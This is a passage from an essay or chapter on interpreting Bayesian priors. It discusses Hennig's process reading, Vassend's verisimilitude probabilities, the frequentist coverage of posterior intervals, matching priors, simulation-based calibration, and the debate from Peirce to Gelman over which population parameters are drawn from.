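By July 2020, Hennig had settled on the first option. The prior should be "an idealistic model of a process that generates parameters for different situations", where the situations all rest on the same information. For the training course with an estimated effect of 10 points and a standard error of 5, this means imagining many courses about which we know as much as we do about this one. Their true effects vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 5, and each course is evaluated in a study of the same size. The effect is positive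 in about 92 per cent of the courses whose estimate is about 10, and this frequency is the posterior probability that the effect is positive.

Hennig kept the proposal almost word for word when revising the 2020 text into a handbook chapter, but claimed less for it. The revision omits two remarks from 2020, that the epistemic reading most Bayesians adopt is "incompatible with frequentism-as-model" and that frequentism-as-model is "a more fitting philosophy" for some unusual uses of priors. It adds the reading of the prior as a technical device. It also adds epistemic-probability-as-model, a counterpart to the main idea, in which people temporarily adopt a model of rational belief without claiming that anyone's beliefs match it. The complaint from 2012 is milder too. In 2020 Hennig wrote that results have no meaning if the kind of probability is unclear, and in the revision that they have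 no *clear* meaning.

### The prior as a technical device

A statistician who chooses a prior only for the performance of the resulting method need not imagine a process that generates parameters or treat the prior as a statement of belief. For the training course, the method is to halve the estimate. In frequentist terms, if the true effect is θ, the halved estimate has an expected squared error of 6.25 + θ²/4, compared with 25 for the original estimate. Halving is therefore better when the true effect is smaller than about 8.7 points in either direction, and worse otherwise. Hennig notes that this trade-off is typical. A prior can improve a method for the parameter values that matter most while making it worse for the rest.

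All of this makes sense without any account of what the prior describes, but the posterior probabilities then have no meaning of their own. Gelman and Hennig advise interpreting only quantities with known error properties, such as the posterior's mean or mode. The statistician can report the estimate of 5 points and how well halving works, but not a 92 per cent probability that the course raises scores. Nor can the statistician interpret a 95 per cent posterior interval until somebody works out how often such intervals contain the true value.

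That is a serious loss, because many people are drawn to Bayesian methods by the prospect of a direct probability for the hypothesis. In 2012 Hennig had asked for the prior to have a "physical" meaning if anyone is to interpret posterior probabilities. Those who adopt the process reading try to supply that meaning simply by imagining a process where they cannot find one.

### What the process reading gains

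Hennig's main argument for the reading is that probability keeps one meaning throughout the calculation, which is correct. In the training course example, the prior, the sampling model and the posterior all describe frequencies in the same imagined collection of courses and studies, so nobody has to convert a chance into a belief. But the all-belief reading of de Finetti and Jaynes also gives probability a single meaning, so consistency alone does not favour Hennig's reading. The 92 per cent is a fact about the imagined collection, and Gelman and Hennig concede that if only one parameter value is ever realised, the information in the posterior "seems to rely strongly on idealization".

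A second gain is that the prior no longer has to be objective or represent any particular person's beliefs. Hennig treats it as one researcher's suggestion for how to imagine the process, given certain information, and other suggestions may be just as good. In the cube factory example, indifference gave three conflicting probabilities for a side under half a foot. On the process reading, each answer belongs to a different machine. A machine that cuts sides to uniformly distributed lengths gives 1/2, and one that fills moulds with uniformly distributed volumes of material gives 1/8. Someone who knows nothing about the factory still cannot tell which machine to imagine, but the disagreement is now about how the factory works rather than what ignorance requires.

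The reading also permits priors that nobody believes. Hennig suggests using best-case and worst-case processes to see what range of conclusions they produce. Suppose that a critic of the training course imagines that such courses do very little, with effects that vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The probability of a positive effect then falls from 0.92 to 0.77. An enthusiast who imagines effects around 10 points with a standard deviation of 5 gets 0.998. Each result is the probability of a positive effect if courses were generally as the critic or the enthusiast imagines.

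Hennig has used such a prior in joint work with M. I. Shamsudheen on whether to check a test's assumptions before using it. They imagined many studies, with λ as the proportion that satisfied the assumptions rather than anyone's belief about a particular study. Under certain conditions, and for a range of values of λ, checking first and choosing between two tests accordingly gave more power than always using either one. It gave no such advantage if the assumptions held in all the studies or in none.

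But believers in epistemic probability try extreme priors too. Hennig's revision cites a 1994 proposal by Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar to analyse clinical trials with a sceptical prior, an enthusiastic one and one that carries little information. Those priors represent attitudes that real people might hold, and the calculation is the same. This may be why the revision dropped the claim to be the more fitting philosophy.

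Finally, Hennig wants priors to be open to rejection, "if not by the data, then by open discussion". A fully specified model can generate any number of artificial data sets to compare with the real one, but with a single parameter value this comparison does little to test the prior. Priors must therefore be challenged mostly through discussion, and the process reading gives critics more to object to. If I offer the prior as a suggestion about how the effects of training courses vary, you can object that courses of this length have almost never raised scores by more than 5 points, and I have to answer that objection. Had I only reported my belief, you could tell me that you do not share it, but that would not show I was wrong to report it.

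Reading a prior this way also makes it less awkward to plan on dropping a model that fails. Such a plan exposes people who treat their probabilities as betting prices to a Dutch book. Someone who imagines a process hasn't committed to any prices, and can give up a poor description of it for the same reasons as any other poor description. They are exposed too if they bet at these probabilities, because the bookmaker's scheme depends on the prices and not on how anyone interprets them.

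### Where the belief went

Hennig admits that modelling the parameter-generating process "will normally indeed rely more on belief and informal knowledge" than on observing parameters as they arise. An opponent can fairly ask whether the process reading then differs from the epistemic reading only in name.

The reply is that a number can be based on judgement without describing that judgement. A doctor who guesses from experience that a patient weighs 80 kilograms is making a claim about the patient, not about the doctor. Likewise, a researcher may rely on informal knowledge of education to say how the effects of courses vary. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a scale could show the doctor to be wrong. For the courses, someone could at least collect other evaluations. When there is no collection of cases, nothing could correct the guess, and it is hard to say what the researcher's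 opinion about the imagined process adds to an opinion about the one real parameter.

Belief also enters Hennig's definition through its requirement that the imagined situations rest on the same information. Suppose one analyst knows only that the course aims to raise test scores, and another also knows that an earlier pilot of it failed. The first imagines courses in general, and the second imagines courses with failed pilots. Both may describe their collections accurately and still give different priors for the same course. The process is therefore not a property of the course. The frequencies are facts about courses, but which frequencies are relevant depends on what the analyst knows. An objective Bayesian, for whom the prior depends only on the information, would not find this strange.

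Hennig compares the two readings in the revision. With frequentism-as-model, a person treats an experiment as if it had a tendency to produce certain frequencies under repetition. With epistemic-probability-as-model, a person treats their uncertainty as if they would bet on future observations according to the model. Hennig considers the two strongly related, partly because someone who judges observations exchangeable will expect stable frequencies anyway, and partly because Bayesian textbooks advise readers to think about repetitions when they choose a prior. The two differ mostly in what the analyst is talking about. Hennig thinks analysts should state this explicitly, and prefers the aleatory version where it is natural to think of a process, because it seems more direct to model the process than to model somebody thinking about it.

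Hennig accepts, however, that the epistemic modeller "has an easier task" in justifying a model when the situation is essentially unrepeatable. This matters a great deal for the claim that *any* prior can model a process, because without repetition the process has to be imagined from scratch. A physicist can still imagine one behind a constant of nature, but the process reading is most convincing for batters and clinical trials, where the prior least needed defending.

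### Probabilities for models known to be false

Under both readings, priors assign probabilities to models that few people think are true. Hennig's process reading explains this simply: the probability of a parameter value is how often the imagined process produces it. The practice is harder to explain on an epistemic reading, because anyone sure that a whole model is false should believe in it to degree 0, whereas a prior over it adds up to 1. Vassend (2018) calls this the interpretive problem in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, and Gelman and Shalizi also noted the conflict.

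Calling models neither true nor false does not help by itself. Vassend asks what it could mean to give odds of 5 to 1 for one such model against another. Assigning probabilities instead to statements like "this is the best of the hypotheses" would leave Bayes' theorem without a likelihood, because such statements do not predict any data. The hypothesis that a coin has a 0.3 chance of heads gives two heads in two tosses a probability of 0.09, but the statement that 0.3 is the best available value does not assign that result any probability.

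Vassend therefore keeps the hypotheses and changes what their probabilities mean. On the verisimilitude interpretation, the probability of a hypothesis is the probability that it is the closest to the truth of those under consideration. On the counterfactual interpretation, which develops Sprenger's proposal, it is the probability that the hypothesis would be true if one of those under consideration were. A hypothesis meets this condition if it is true in the possible world most similar to ours in which one of them holds. Vassend argues that the two interpretations are equivalent, because any ranking of hypotheses by closeness to the truth yields a ranking of worlds by similarity to ours, and vice versa. If one of the hypotheses is true and ranks above all the others, both interpretations agree with the ordinary one.

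How to measure closeness to the truth depends on one's goals. In Vassend's example, researchers fit straight lines to the relation between air pressure and the highest wind speed in a tropical storm, although they know that the true relation is a curve. They also know that wind speed changes only slowly with pressure, and they know its value at one end of the range. An engineer designing a building to withstand storms cares about a line's largest error anywhere in the range. By this measure, some very steep lines cannot be closest to the truth, so they should get a prior probability of 0. If one cares instead about the smallest gap between line and curve, any line that crosses the curve is as close as possible, and steep lines deserve more probability because they are more likely to cross it. The same knowledge thus supports opposite priors, depending on what the line is for. Hennig's priors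 also depend on the aim of the analysis, but there the aim affects which process one chooses to imagine.

Niiniluoto (2022), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, calls Vassend's intuition basically correct but thinks the technical details "need elaboration and correction", using tools from his own 1987 book *Truthlikeness*. The details matter when hypotheses tie. If the closest line is the one with the smallest gap between it and the curve, every line that crosses the curve ties for closest. Two lines that are certain to cross it then each have probability 1 of being closest, so the probabilities add up to more than 1. Vassend's version of the addition axiom applies only when at most one hypothesis can be closest, which avoids a contradiction but leaves these cases without an ordinary prior.

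Learning from data raises another difficulty. Suppose our two hypotheses are that a coin's chance of heads is 0.5 and that it is 0.8, but we know that the real chance is either 0.6 or 0.9, each with probability one half. The 0.5 hypothesis is closer to the truth if the chance is 0.6, and the 0.8 hypothesis is closer if it is 0.9, so each has a verisimilitude probability of one half. Now suppose 20 tosses give 14 heads. Bayes' theorem with the likelihoods of the two hypotheses raises the probability of the 0.8 hypothesis to about 0.75. But 14 heads are much more likely with a chance of 0.6 than with 0.9, so the probability that the 0.8 hypothesis is closer to the truth is really about 0.07. The two results differ because the prior concerns which hypothesis is closer to the truth, while the likelihoods give the probability of the data if a hypothesis were exactly true. Vassend recognises that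 the new interpretations may call for a different measure of evidence and a different rule for updating, but does not pursue this.

On Hennig's reading, there is no such mismatch. If a process produced equal numbers of fair coins and 0.8 coins, 75 per cent of the coins that gave 14 heads in 20 tosses would be 0.8 coins. The calculation is correct for the process the analyst imagined but badly misleading for this coin.

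## What does a posterior guarantee if parameters are drawn from the prior, and if they are not?

A 95 per cent posterior interval is a range of parameter values with posterior probability 0.95. If some process produces parameter values with the frequencies given by the prior, and the sampling model is also right, such intervals contain the true value 95 per cent of the time over many repetitions of the process. This holds for every model and every sample size.

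### Why the average coverage is right

Each repetition consists of two draws and a calculation. The process draws θ from the prior π(θ) and then data y from the sampling model, and the statistician works out an interval C(y) from the data alone. Now put all the repetitions with the same data into one pile. Within a pile, the frequencies of the different θs are the posterior probabilities, just as 80 per cent of the coins that gave three heads were biased. So 95 per cent of the θs in each pile lie in that pile's interval, and if this is true of every pile, it is true of all the repetitions together. In symbols, with m(y) for the overall density of the data,

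P(θ in C(y)) = ∫ P(θ in C(y) | y) m(y) dy = ∫ 0.95 m(y) dy = 0.95.

We could also have sorted the repetitions by θ. Among those with a particular θ, the proportion whose interval contains it is the coverage at θ, written c(θ), which is the figure frequentists usually quote. Both ways of sorting use the same repetitions, so

∫ c(θ) π(θ) dθ = 0.95.

The theorem therefore fixes the average of c(θ), with the prior as weights, but not its value at any particular θ.

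Rubin (1984) argued in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* that applied Bayesians should calculate frequencies as well as posteriors, including frequencies that tie their posterior statements to real-world events. A common view in the 1980s was that a Bayesian should put all the effort into specifying one model and then apply Bayes' theorem. The theorem gives the frequency with which posterior statements should come true if the whole model is right, including the prior, so it is the standard against which to compare what actually happens.

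### The training course again

If we measure the effect of the training course in units of 5 points, the prior and the study's error both have a standard deviation of 1. Then θ ~ N(0, 1) and, given θ, y ~ N(θ, 1). The posterior is N(y/2, 1/2), with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the 95 per cent interval is y/2 ± 1.39.

The coverage at θ follows from y = θ + z, where z is the study's error. The interval contains θ if (θ + z)/2 is within 1.39 of θ, which means that z − θ lies between −2.77 and 2.77. If θ = 0, the interval misses only when the error exceeds 2.77 in absolute value, so the coverage is 0.99. If θ = 3, the interval contains θ only when z is above 0.23, so the coverage is 0.41. If θ is drawn from the prior, z − θ has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. Since 2.77 is 1.96 standard deviations, the average coverage is exactly 0.95.

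The usual confidence interval, y ± 1.96, does not use the prior. It is wider than the posterior interval (3.92 against 2.77) and has coverage 0.95 at every θ. The table compares the two intervals when the same repetitions are grouped by θ and when they are grouped by y.

| Repetitions | Posterior interval, y/2 ± 1.39 | Confidence interval, y ± 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| with θ = 0 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| with θ = 2 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
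| with θ = 3 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| with y = 0 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| with y = 3 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| with y = 4 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| all, with θ drawn from N(0, 1) | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The confidence interval is reliable for any fixed true effect, and the posterior interval is reliable for any observed estimate if the prior is correct. But when a course raises scores by 15 points (θ = 3), the posterior interval contains 15 in only 41 per cent of studies. And if courses vary as the prior states, the confidence interval from a study that estimates 20 points (y = 4) contains the true effect less than half the time.

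The last four rows of the posterior column depend on the prior being right. Suppose the effects of courses have a standard deviation of 3 rather than 1. Then z − θ has variance 10, and the posterior intervals contain the true effect in only about 62 per cent of repetitions, although the statistician still reports 95. The confidence interval still has 95 per cent coverage, because it has that coverage at every θ and therefore on average over any collection of θs.

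A wrong prior also makes it matter when an experimenter stops collecting data. If θ comes from the prior, the experimenter can check the results after each observation and stop at any point, and the posterior will still be right across repetitions that produce the same data. Suppose instead that θ is 0, the prior is flat (equally dense everywhere), and the experimenter stops as soon as the posterior interval excludes 0, or after five observations at the latest. The final interval then misses the true value in about 14 per cent of experiments. Rubin's later paper *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* concludes that accurate Bayesian coverage, whatever truth generated the data, is "essentially impossible in practice".

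### The demand for calibration at every θ

Reid and Cox (2015), in *On Some Principles of Statistical Inference*, call it unacceptable if regions of high probability are systematically misleading in repeated use. Reid later expressed this requirement in two equations. If L(y) is a lower limit such that the posterior probability of θ ≥ L(y) is 0.95, then for each fixed θ the limit should also fall below θ in 95 per cent of samples from the model. In the training course example, L(y) = y/2 − 1.16, and if the true θ is −2, the limit falls below it in only 63 per cent of samples.

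This demand is stronger than what the theorem guarantees, and it is attractive because nobody has to know where the parameters come from. Berger (2023), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, distinguishes repeated use of a method on different real problems from imaginary repetitions of one problem with its parameter held fixed. He thinks the first is what matters in the end, and his gold standard is that reported accuracy should match actual accuracy over the real problems. Suppose many people use a computer program whose intervals claim 90 per cent confidence on average, but only 70 per cent of them contain the truth. Berger argues that this would be a bad program even if all its users were subjective Bayesians. It could happen if the program helped them choose priors that were too narrow, such as one with a standard deviation of 1 where the effects have a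 standard deviation of 3.

Coverage of 0.95 at every θ is sufficient but not necessary to meet Berger's standard. Bayarri and Berger (2004), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, give the example of a nominal 95 per cent interval for the chance of success θ, based on 50 trials. Its actual coverage fluctuates with θ, from 0.884 at θ = 0.049 to 1 at θ = 0. By a strict textbook definition, it is an 88.4 per cent interval. However, nobody meets a series of problems that all have θ = 0.049, and the coverage averaged over a small neighbourhood of each θ is close to 0.95 everywhere.

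This seems a reasonable relaxation of the demand, but it does not justify the prior for the training course. If the effects of a series of courses vary around θ = 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average coverage of the posterior intervals is still only 0.42. Almost any spread of parameters evens out the binomial interval's errors, but the normal interval's errors even out only if the parameters are spread around the centre of the prior.

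Correct coverage at every θ does not guarantee a sensible statement about the data in hand either. Bayarri and Berger illustrate this with two observations, each of which equals θ + 1 or θ − 1 with equal probability. If the observations differ, their average must be θ. If they agree, one can only guess, say by subtracting 1. This rule finds θ 75 per cent of the time, whatever θ is. Yet anyone who has seen the data knows that the answer is certainly right if the observations differ and has a one-half chance of being right if they agree. A flat prior gives these same probabilities. Reid and Cox accept that the repetitions used to calculate coverage must resemble the data under analysis in important respects, but it is difficult to decide which ones.

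For a single normal mean, the flat prior meets Reid and Cox's demand exactly, because it gives the posterior N(y, 1), whose limits are the same as the usual confidence limits. But it can still lead to losing bets. When y = 1, an estimate one standard error above zero, Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian statistics*, point out that the flat prior gives a probability of 0.84 that the effect is positive, so its user should accept odds of 5 to 1 on a result that most researchers would regard as noise. If true effects vary around 0 with a standard deviation of one standard error, which Gelman and Yao think is a more reasonable description of many fields, only 76 per cent of the effects with this estimate are positive. Someone who repeatedly staked 5 pounds to win 1 would then lose about 44 pence per bet on average.

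Gelman and Yao say that the 0.84 is still correct for the problem as stated. Anyone who claims that such bets lose money overall is claiming that the scenarios we average over are distributed differently from the prior. This applies Hennig's reading of a prior to one that people usually choose because they think it assumes nothing.

### Priors that match confidence limits

A matching prior is one whose posterior limits have the right coverage at each θ, at least approximately. With plenty of data, almost any prior comes close. Suppose the study of the training course is repeated n times and θ is −2. With the N(0, 1) prior, the 95 per cent lower limit falls below θ in 63 per cent of cases for n = 1, 92.7 per cent for n = 100 and 94.8 per cent for n = 10,000. The shortfall from 95 per cent is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so it shrinks by a factor of about 10 each time n grows by a factor of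 100.

Intervals with equal probability in both tails have much more accurate coverage. At n = 100, the two-sided interval already has 94.7 per cent coverage, because the errors at the upper and lower limits have opposite signs and nearly cancel. The coverage error is proportional to 1/n, a result that John Hartigan proved for essentially any prior that excludes no parameter values and that Berger calls "astonishing".

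For a model with a single parameter, one prior achieves the faster rate for one-sided limits as well. It is the one that Harold Jeffreys proposed,

π(θ) ∝ √i(θ),

where i(θ) is the Fisher information, the average curvature of the log-likelihood at θ. It measures how sharply the data distinguish θ from neighbouring values. For a coin toss, i(θ) = 1/(θ(1−θ)), so Jeffreys' prior is proportional to 1/√(θ(1−θ)) and is about five times as dense at θ = 0.01 as at θ = 0.5. The reason it works is that any single parameter has a scale on which the data are about equally informative everywhere. On that scale the problem resembles the estimation of a normal mean with a known error, for which a flat prior matches exactly, and Jeffreys' prior is the flat prior on that scale. It is also one of the rules that give the same answer however one describes the problem.

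Jeffreys' prior is hard to read as a description of a process that generates parameters. For coins, it would mean that about 13 per cent of them land on the same side more than 99 per cent of the time, which is not true of any ordinary collection. The prior also depends on the experiment. If someone tosses the coin until it has landed heads a fixed number of times, rather than tossing it a fixed number of times, the Fisher information changes and Jeffreys' prior becomes proportional to 1/(θ√(1−θ)). The process that made the coin could not depend on when somebody would later stop tossing it. The case for Jeffreys' prior is that it produces limits with good coverage, which makes it a technical device in Gelman and Hennig's sense.

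### Many parameters

Default priors sometimes work very well for quantities that depend on several parameters. Bayarri and Berger consider a diagnostic test where the prevalence of the disease, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are all unknown, with 20 observations for each. The quantity of interest is the probability that a person who tests positive has the disease. With Jeffreys' prior for each of the three rates, the 95 per cent intervals missed the true value in 4.7 to 5.6 per cent of simulations at the three settings reported. A standard non-Bayesian method missed in only 0.2 per cent at one setting, so its intervals were needlessly wide there.

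In other cases the posterior is badly wrong, as in an example Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott invented in 1948. Suppose someone weighs 100 objects twice each on the same scale to find the variance σ² of its errors. There are 101 parameters, the 100 weights and σ. Jeffreys' prior for several parameters, which uses the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, is proportional to 1/σ¹⁰¹ here. If the true variance is 1, the posterior mean of σ² is typically about 0.505 with a posterior standard deviation of about 0.05, so the true value is about ten standard deviations away. Weighing more objects concentrates the posterior more tightly around the wrong value, one half. As a model of how scales are generated, this prior makes scales with tiny errors overwhelmingly common, and more so the more objects someone plans to weigh. With a prior proportional to 1/σ, the posterior mean is typically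 about 1.02.

Charles Stein's example from 1959 needs only a flat prior. There are d unknown means θ₁ to θ_d, each with one observation yᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, 1), and the quantity of interest is the sum of their squares,

ψ = θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ_d².

With a flat prior on every mean, the posterior for θᵢ is N(yᵢ, 1), and the interval yᵢ ± 1.96 has 95% coverage for each mean. Suppose d = 100 and the true ψ is 100.

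1. Each yᵢ² is on average 1 larger than θᵢ², because of the error in yᵢ. The sum of the yᵢ² is therefore about ψ + d = 200.
2. In the posterior, the average of θᵢ² is yᵢ² + 1, because the posterior for θᵢ has variance 1. The posterior mean of ψ is therefore the sum of the yᵢ² plus 100.
3. On average, then, the posterior mean of ψ is ψ + 2d = 300.

The posterior standard deviation is only about 32, so a 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 240 to 360 and practically never contains 100. Reid and Cox call this inference "completely mis-calibrated". The posterior nearly always assigns a probability close to 1 to the false statement that ψ is greater than 200. Critics of Bayesian statistics call this false confidence.

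The error arises because noise inflated the sum of squares by 100, and the flat prior leads the analyst to add another 100 when a good estimate would subtract 100.

The reason becomes clear if we treat the flat prior as a process that generates the means. Nothing can be drawn from a distribution that is equally dense over an infinite line, so let each mean come from a uniform distribution between −1,000 and 1,000, which gives almost the same posterior. The average squared mean is then about 333,000, and ψ is typically about 33 million. The chance that this process produces a ψ of 100 or less is about 1 in 10²⁷⁰. The average-coverage theorem holds for this process, and the posterior intervals for ψ contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. When ψ is 33 million, the sum of the yᵢ² varies by more than 11,000 from one experiment to the next, so an error of 200 makes no visible difference.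 The theorem guarantees coverage only on average over draws from the prior, and almost all of those draws have enormous means, unlike the small means in the example.

A prior that fits the actual means removes the problem. If we estimate the variance of the θs from the data, as for the batters, but fix their mean at 0, the posterior mean of ψ is the sum of the yᵢ² minus 100, which is right on average. The interval must still allow for uncertainty in the estimated variance.

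One can also design a matching prior for ψ. According to Reid, a matching prior for one parameter among several must satisfy a differential equation that involves the information about that parameter, and in general no single prior satisfies the equations for all of them. For Stein's problem, the matching prior is flat in √ψ, the length of the vector of means, and not in the means themselves. An analyst who wants limits for θ₁ and for ψ from the same data therefore needs two priors. To match confidence limits more closely, the prior must also depend on the data. Reid concludes that probabilities from such priors have no meaning apart from their behaviour as confidence limits, and doubts that there is much point in using a prior to obtain them.

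A matching prior for 100 means can depend on which function of them we want to estimate. This counts against reading matching priors as models of how parameters arise, since one process can't have generated the same means from two different distributions. A prior that does model the process is the same for all questions, but it guarantees only average coverage, and only if the parameters vary as it states. Reid and Cox suggest that the ideal might be an impersonal prior with well-calibrated results, but they call the construction of such priors "elusive".

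### Checking the computation by simulation

A computer can always draw θ from a proper prior (one that adds up to 1), so statisticians can make the theorem's condition true by simulation. Few realistic models have a posterior with a simple formula, so analysts usually rely on programs that draw a large sample of θs approximately from it. Statisticians use the simulations to check these programs, which may contain mistakes or approximate the posterior poorly. In the post *Bayesian Posteriors are Calibrated by Definition*, the writer recalls asking Andrew Gelman whether intervals have the right coverage if one generates parameters from the prior and data from the parameters. Gelman said they do and recommended a 2006 paper on validating software that he wrote with Samantha Cook and Rubin.

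*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018), by Talts and colleagues, turned the idea into a procedure that suits programs of this kind:

1. Draw a value θ₀ from the prior.
2. Draw an artificial data set from the sampling model with θ = θ₀.
3. Run the program on these data to get, say, 99 draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 are smaller than θ₀. This number, between 0 and 99, is the rank of θ₀.
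5. Repeat the whole procedure many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the program works, the histogram should be flat apart from random variation. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page on the website of Stan, a program for Bayesian computation, explains why. The pair of θ₀ and its data came from the joint distribution, so given those data, θ₀ is a draw from the posterior. It is then one of 100 draws from the same distribution, so each rank is equally likely.

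If a programmer working on the training course enters the posterior variance, 0.5, where the software expects the standard deviation, 0.71, the draws will be too close together. θ₀ will then lie outside them too often, and the ranks will pile up at both ends of the histogram. The central 95 per cent interval will miss θ₀ about 17 per cent of the time. Overstating the uncertainty instead produces a hump in the middle, as *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) explains, and a lopsided histogram is a sign of bias. An equivalent statement of the underlying property in the same paper is that the posteriors, averaged over all simulated data sets, should equal the prior. For the training course, the posterior mean, y/2, has variance 1/2 across data sets, each posterior has variance 1/2, and these add up to the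 prior's variance of 1.

A simpler check is to pick one true value, simulate data from it and see whether the interval contains that value. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that this can mislead, because Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior. Someone who tested the training course program at θ = 3 would find that the interval missed 59 per cent of the time, and might look for a mistake in a correct program. The full procedure requires fitting the model many times.

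The simulated parameters come from the same prior that the program uses, so the histogram can't reveal that the prior is wrong. Talts and colleagues therefore limit the method to checking the computation and leave the model's assumptions to other checks. In *The virtue of fake universes*, Keith O'Rourke treats each draw from the prior as a made-up universe in which the analyst knows the truth and can see what the posterior would have been. One commenter accepts this as a way to understand the calculation but denies that a prior for the strength of gravity describes how often gravity takes different values. The check still works if the commenter is right, because a random number generator reproduces the frequencies of a proper prior whatever the prior means.

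Analysts can, however, generate the parameters from one model and fit another to see how much a mismatch would affect the results, and *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) compares models in this way. If the simulated effects of training courses have a standard deviation of 3 and the analysis assumes 1, the ranks pile up at the ends, and the interval misses the true effect 38 per cent of the time. The rank histogram is flat if both use 1 or both use 3, so a flat histogram is not evidence about how much the effects of real courses vary.

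## From which population are the parameters supposed to be drawn?

Anyone who wants to know how much the effects of real training courses vary has to decide which courses to count. They could count all courses, all courses of the same length, or only those that somebody has evaluated. For a constant of nature, there seems to be no population from which its value could have been drawn.

### Universes and blackberries

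Peirce (1878) raised the second difficulty in *The Probability of Induction*, which attacks the rule of succession. The rule gives a probability of (m+1)/(m+2) that something will happen again after happening m times in a row. In one popular illustration, a visitor who has never heard of tides watches the sea rise m times in the Bay of Biscay. To derive the formula, its defenders imagined a row of urns, one for each possible proportion of white balls, and treated Nature as an urn picked from the row. Peirce saw no reason to think that Nature came from such a row. One could equally well imagine that somebody filled every urn at random from one well-mixed granary of balls, and then the colours already drawn would be no guide to the next.

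Peirce wrote that probabilities for different arrangements of Nature would make sense "if universes were as plenty as blackberries". We could then put many of them in a bag, shake it, draw a sample and count how many had each arrangement. But a higher universe would contain us and the bag, and this method could not give probabilities for that universe's arrangement. A physicist who believes in many universes with different constants therefore has a population from which the constants could be drawn, but none for the laws that produce the universes.

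This objection is decisive against anyone who claims that a prior for a single constant describes a frequency in the world. Hennig makes no such claim, and only asks people to imagine a process. But an imagined population of gravitational constants contains only what somebody has imagined putting into it, so nobody can learn anything unexpected from it. The people who analysed the database of 23,551 clinical trials could find results they had not expected, such as a median power of 13 per cent.

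Peirce preferred to ask how often a method of reasoning leads to the truth. If an urn has a proportion p of white balls and someone draws s balls, replacing each one, the proportion of white balls in the sample will be within 1.163 × √(2p(1−p)/s) of p nine times out of ten. For 100 balls and p = 1/2, that is a margin of 0.08. The calculation involves repeated samples from one urn, so it doesn't require a population of urns. Neyman's confidence intervals, introduced more than fifty years later, follow the same logic.

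### "Fixed but unknown"

The mathematician William Feller made a similar complaint in a classic 1950 probability textbook. Feller's example was an engineer who checks the quality of what a machine produces. The engineer wants to know about that machine, and "an infinite population of machines" does not come into it. Gelman and Robert (2010), in *Not only defended but also applied*, reply that Feller misunderstood what Bayesians do. For a Bayesian, as for anyone else, the parameter of this machine is typically fixed but unknown, and only the knowledge about it is modelled as random. Bayesians even assign distributions to quantities that nobody could imagine a random process generating, such as Hubble's constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding, or the weight of party identification in a model of voting. Gelman and Robert see no inconsistency in this, because they take a prior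 to describe the modeller's uncertainty.

They also think that Feller reverses the usual roles. Frequentists normally confine their claims to populations of repetitions, while Bayesians make claims about the case at hand.

The objection shows that a prior does not have to describe a population, but it does not rule this out, because a fixed quantity can still be treated as if it might have been different. For example, last March's unemployment figure is fixed, but economists model it as the output of a random process.

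Mayo (2013), in *Does statistics have an ontology?*, quotes the passage on Hubble's constant and draws nearly the opposite lesson. Mayo, a philosopher who defends significance tests, finds "the modeler's uncertainty about the parameter" one of the least clear ideas in Bayesian modelling. In most examples Mayo has seen, it seems better to imagine that a random process generated the parameter. Mayo agrees that we can measure how well the evidence supports a claim about a fixed parameter, but does not think that such measures obey the probability calculus.

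Mayo, a critic of Bayesian methods, prefers the reading that Hennig recommends but does not think it helps Bayesians much. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had suggested that scientists might one day estimate how often hypotheses of a given type are true, and that this frequency could serve as a probability. Mayo objects that one could count many sets of hypotheses, and doubts that any such count would help in judging the evidence for a particular one. Like Peirce, Mayo would rather count how often evidence of a given strength turns up when the hypothesis is false.

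Commenting on Mayo's post, the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that sampling models raise the same question. Political scientists calculate standard errors from a set of nations, and Glymour asked where the distribution of nations was. The econometrician Aris Spanos answered that a model describes a mechanism and needs no population, as long as the data look like a typical product of that mechanism. This answer works for a hundred observations, which can show a pattern or fail to show one, but not for a single parameter value, which has no pattern.

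### Gelman's true prior

For Gelman, the population is all the problems to which a model will be fitted. A statistician can be thought of as a computer with built-in assumptions that takes in data and returns inferences, which leaves only the choice of which data to feed to which model. Each time somebody uses the model, there is some true parameter value. Gelman defines the true prior as the distribution of these values over all those problems, and regards any prior that people actually use as an approximation to it. He argues that Bayesian statistics is frequentist in this sense.

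On this definition, even Hubble's constant belongs to an odd but real population, made up of all the quantities that people estimate with the same model.

Gelman repeated the idea in 2020 when discussing Hennig's paper on frequentism-as-model, writing that we will never know the true prior, but "the point is that it exists". Hennig disagreed, replying that this claim would be very hard to make precise or to check, and that frequentism-as-model deliberately asks people only to imagine such a distribution.

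Gelman's claim requires every use of the model to have a true parameter value and the list of uses to be definite. The first requirement holds if the parameter is a physical quantity. It is doubtful for the weight of party identification in a model of voting, because that weight has a true value only if the model is right, and Gelman does not believe that such models are right.

The second requirement is circular. The list contains the problems to which people will fit this model, *including its prior*, so it can change when the prior does. Suppose that the parameters follow N(0, 1) in half of all problems and N(0, 9), with a standard deviation of 3, in the other half. If analysts use a separate model for each half, both priors are true in Gelman's sense. If they use one model for all the problems, with an equal mixture of the two distributions as its prior, that prior is also true. Analysts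 can therefore use the definition to check whether their prior suits their practice, but not to decide which practice to adopt.

Hennig's version avoids these problems because it makes no claim about what exists. But it also leaves nothing for a prior to approximate, so someone's choice of population can be unpersuasive but not wrong. Hennig conceded in the same discussion that it is often unclear which situations a prior should cover. It might cover all the situations in which someone would apply the method, or all problems with a similar subject matter, "whatever that means". Hennig also thought that people would probably choose the prior in much the same way as if it stated their beliefs.

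### Lead in drinking water

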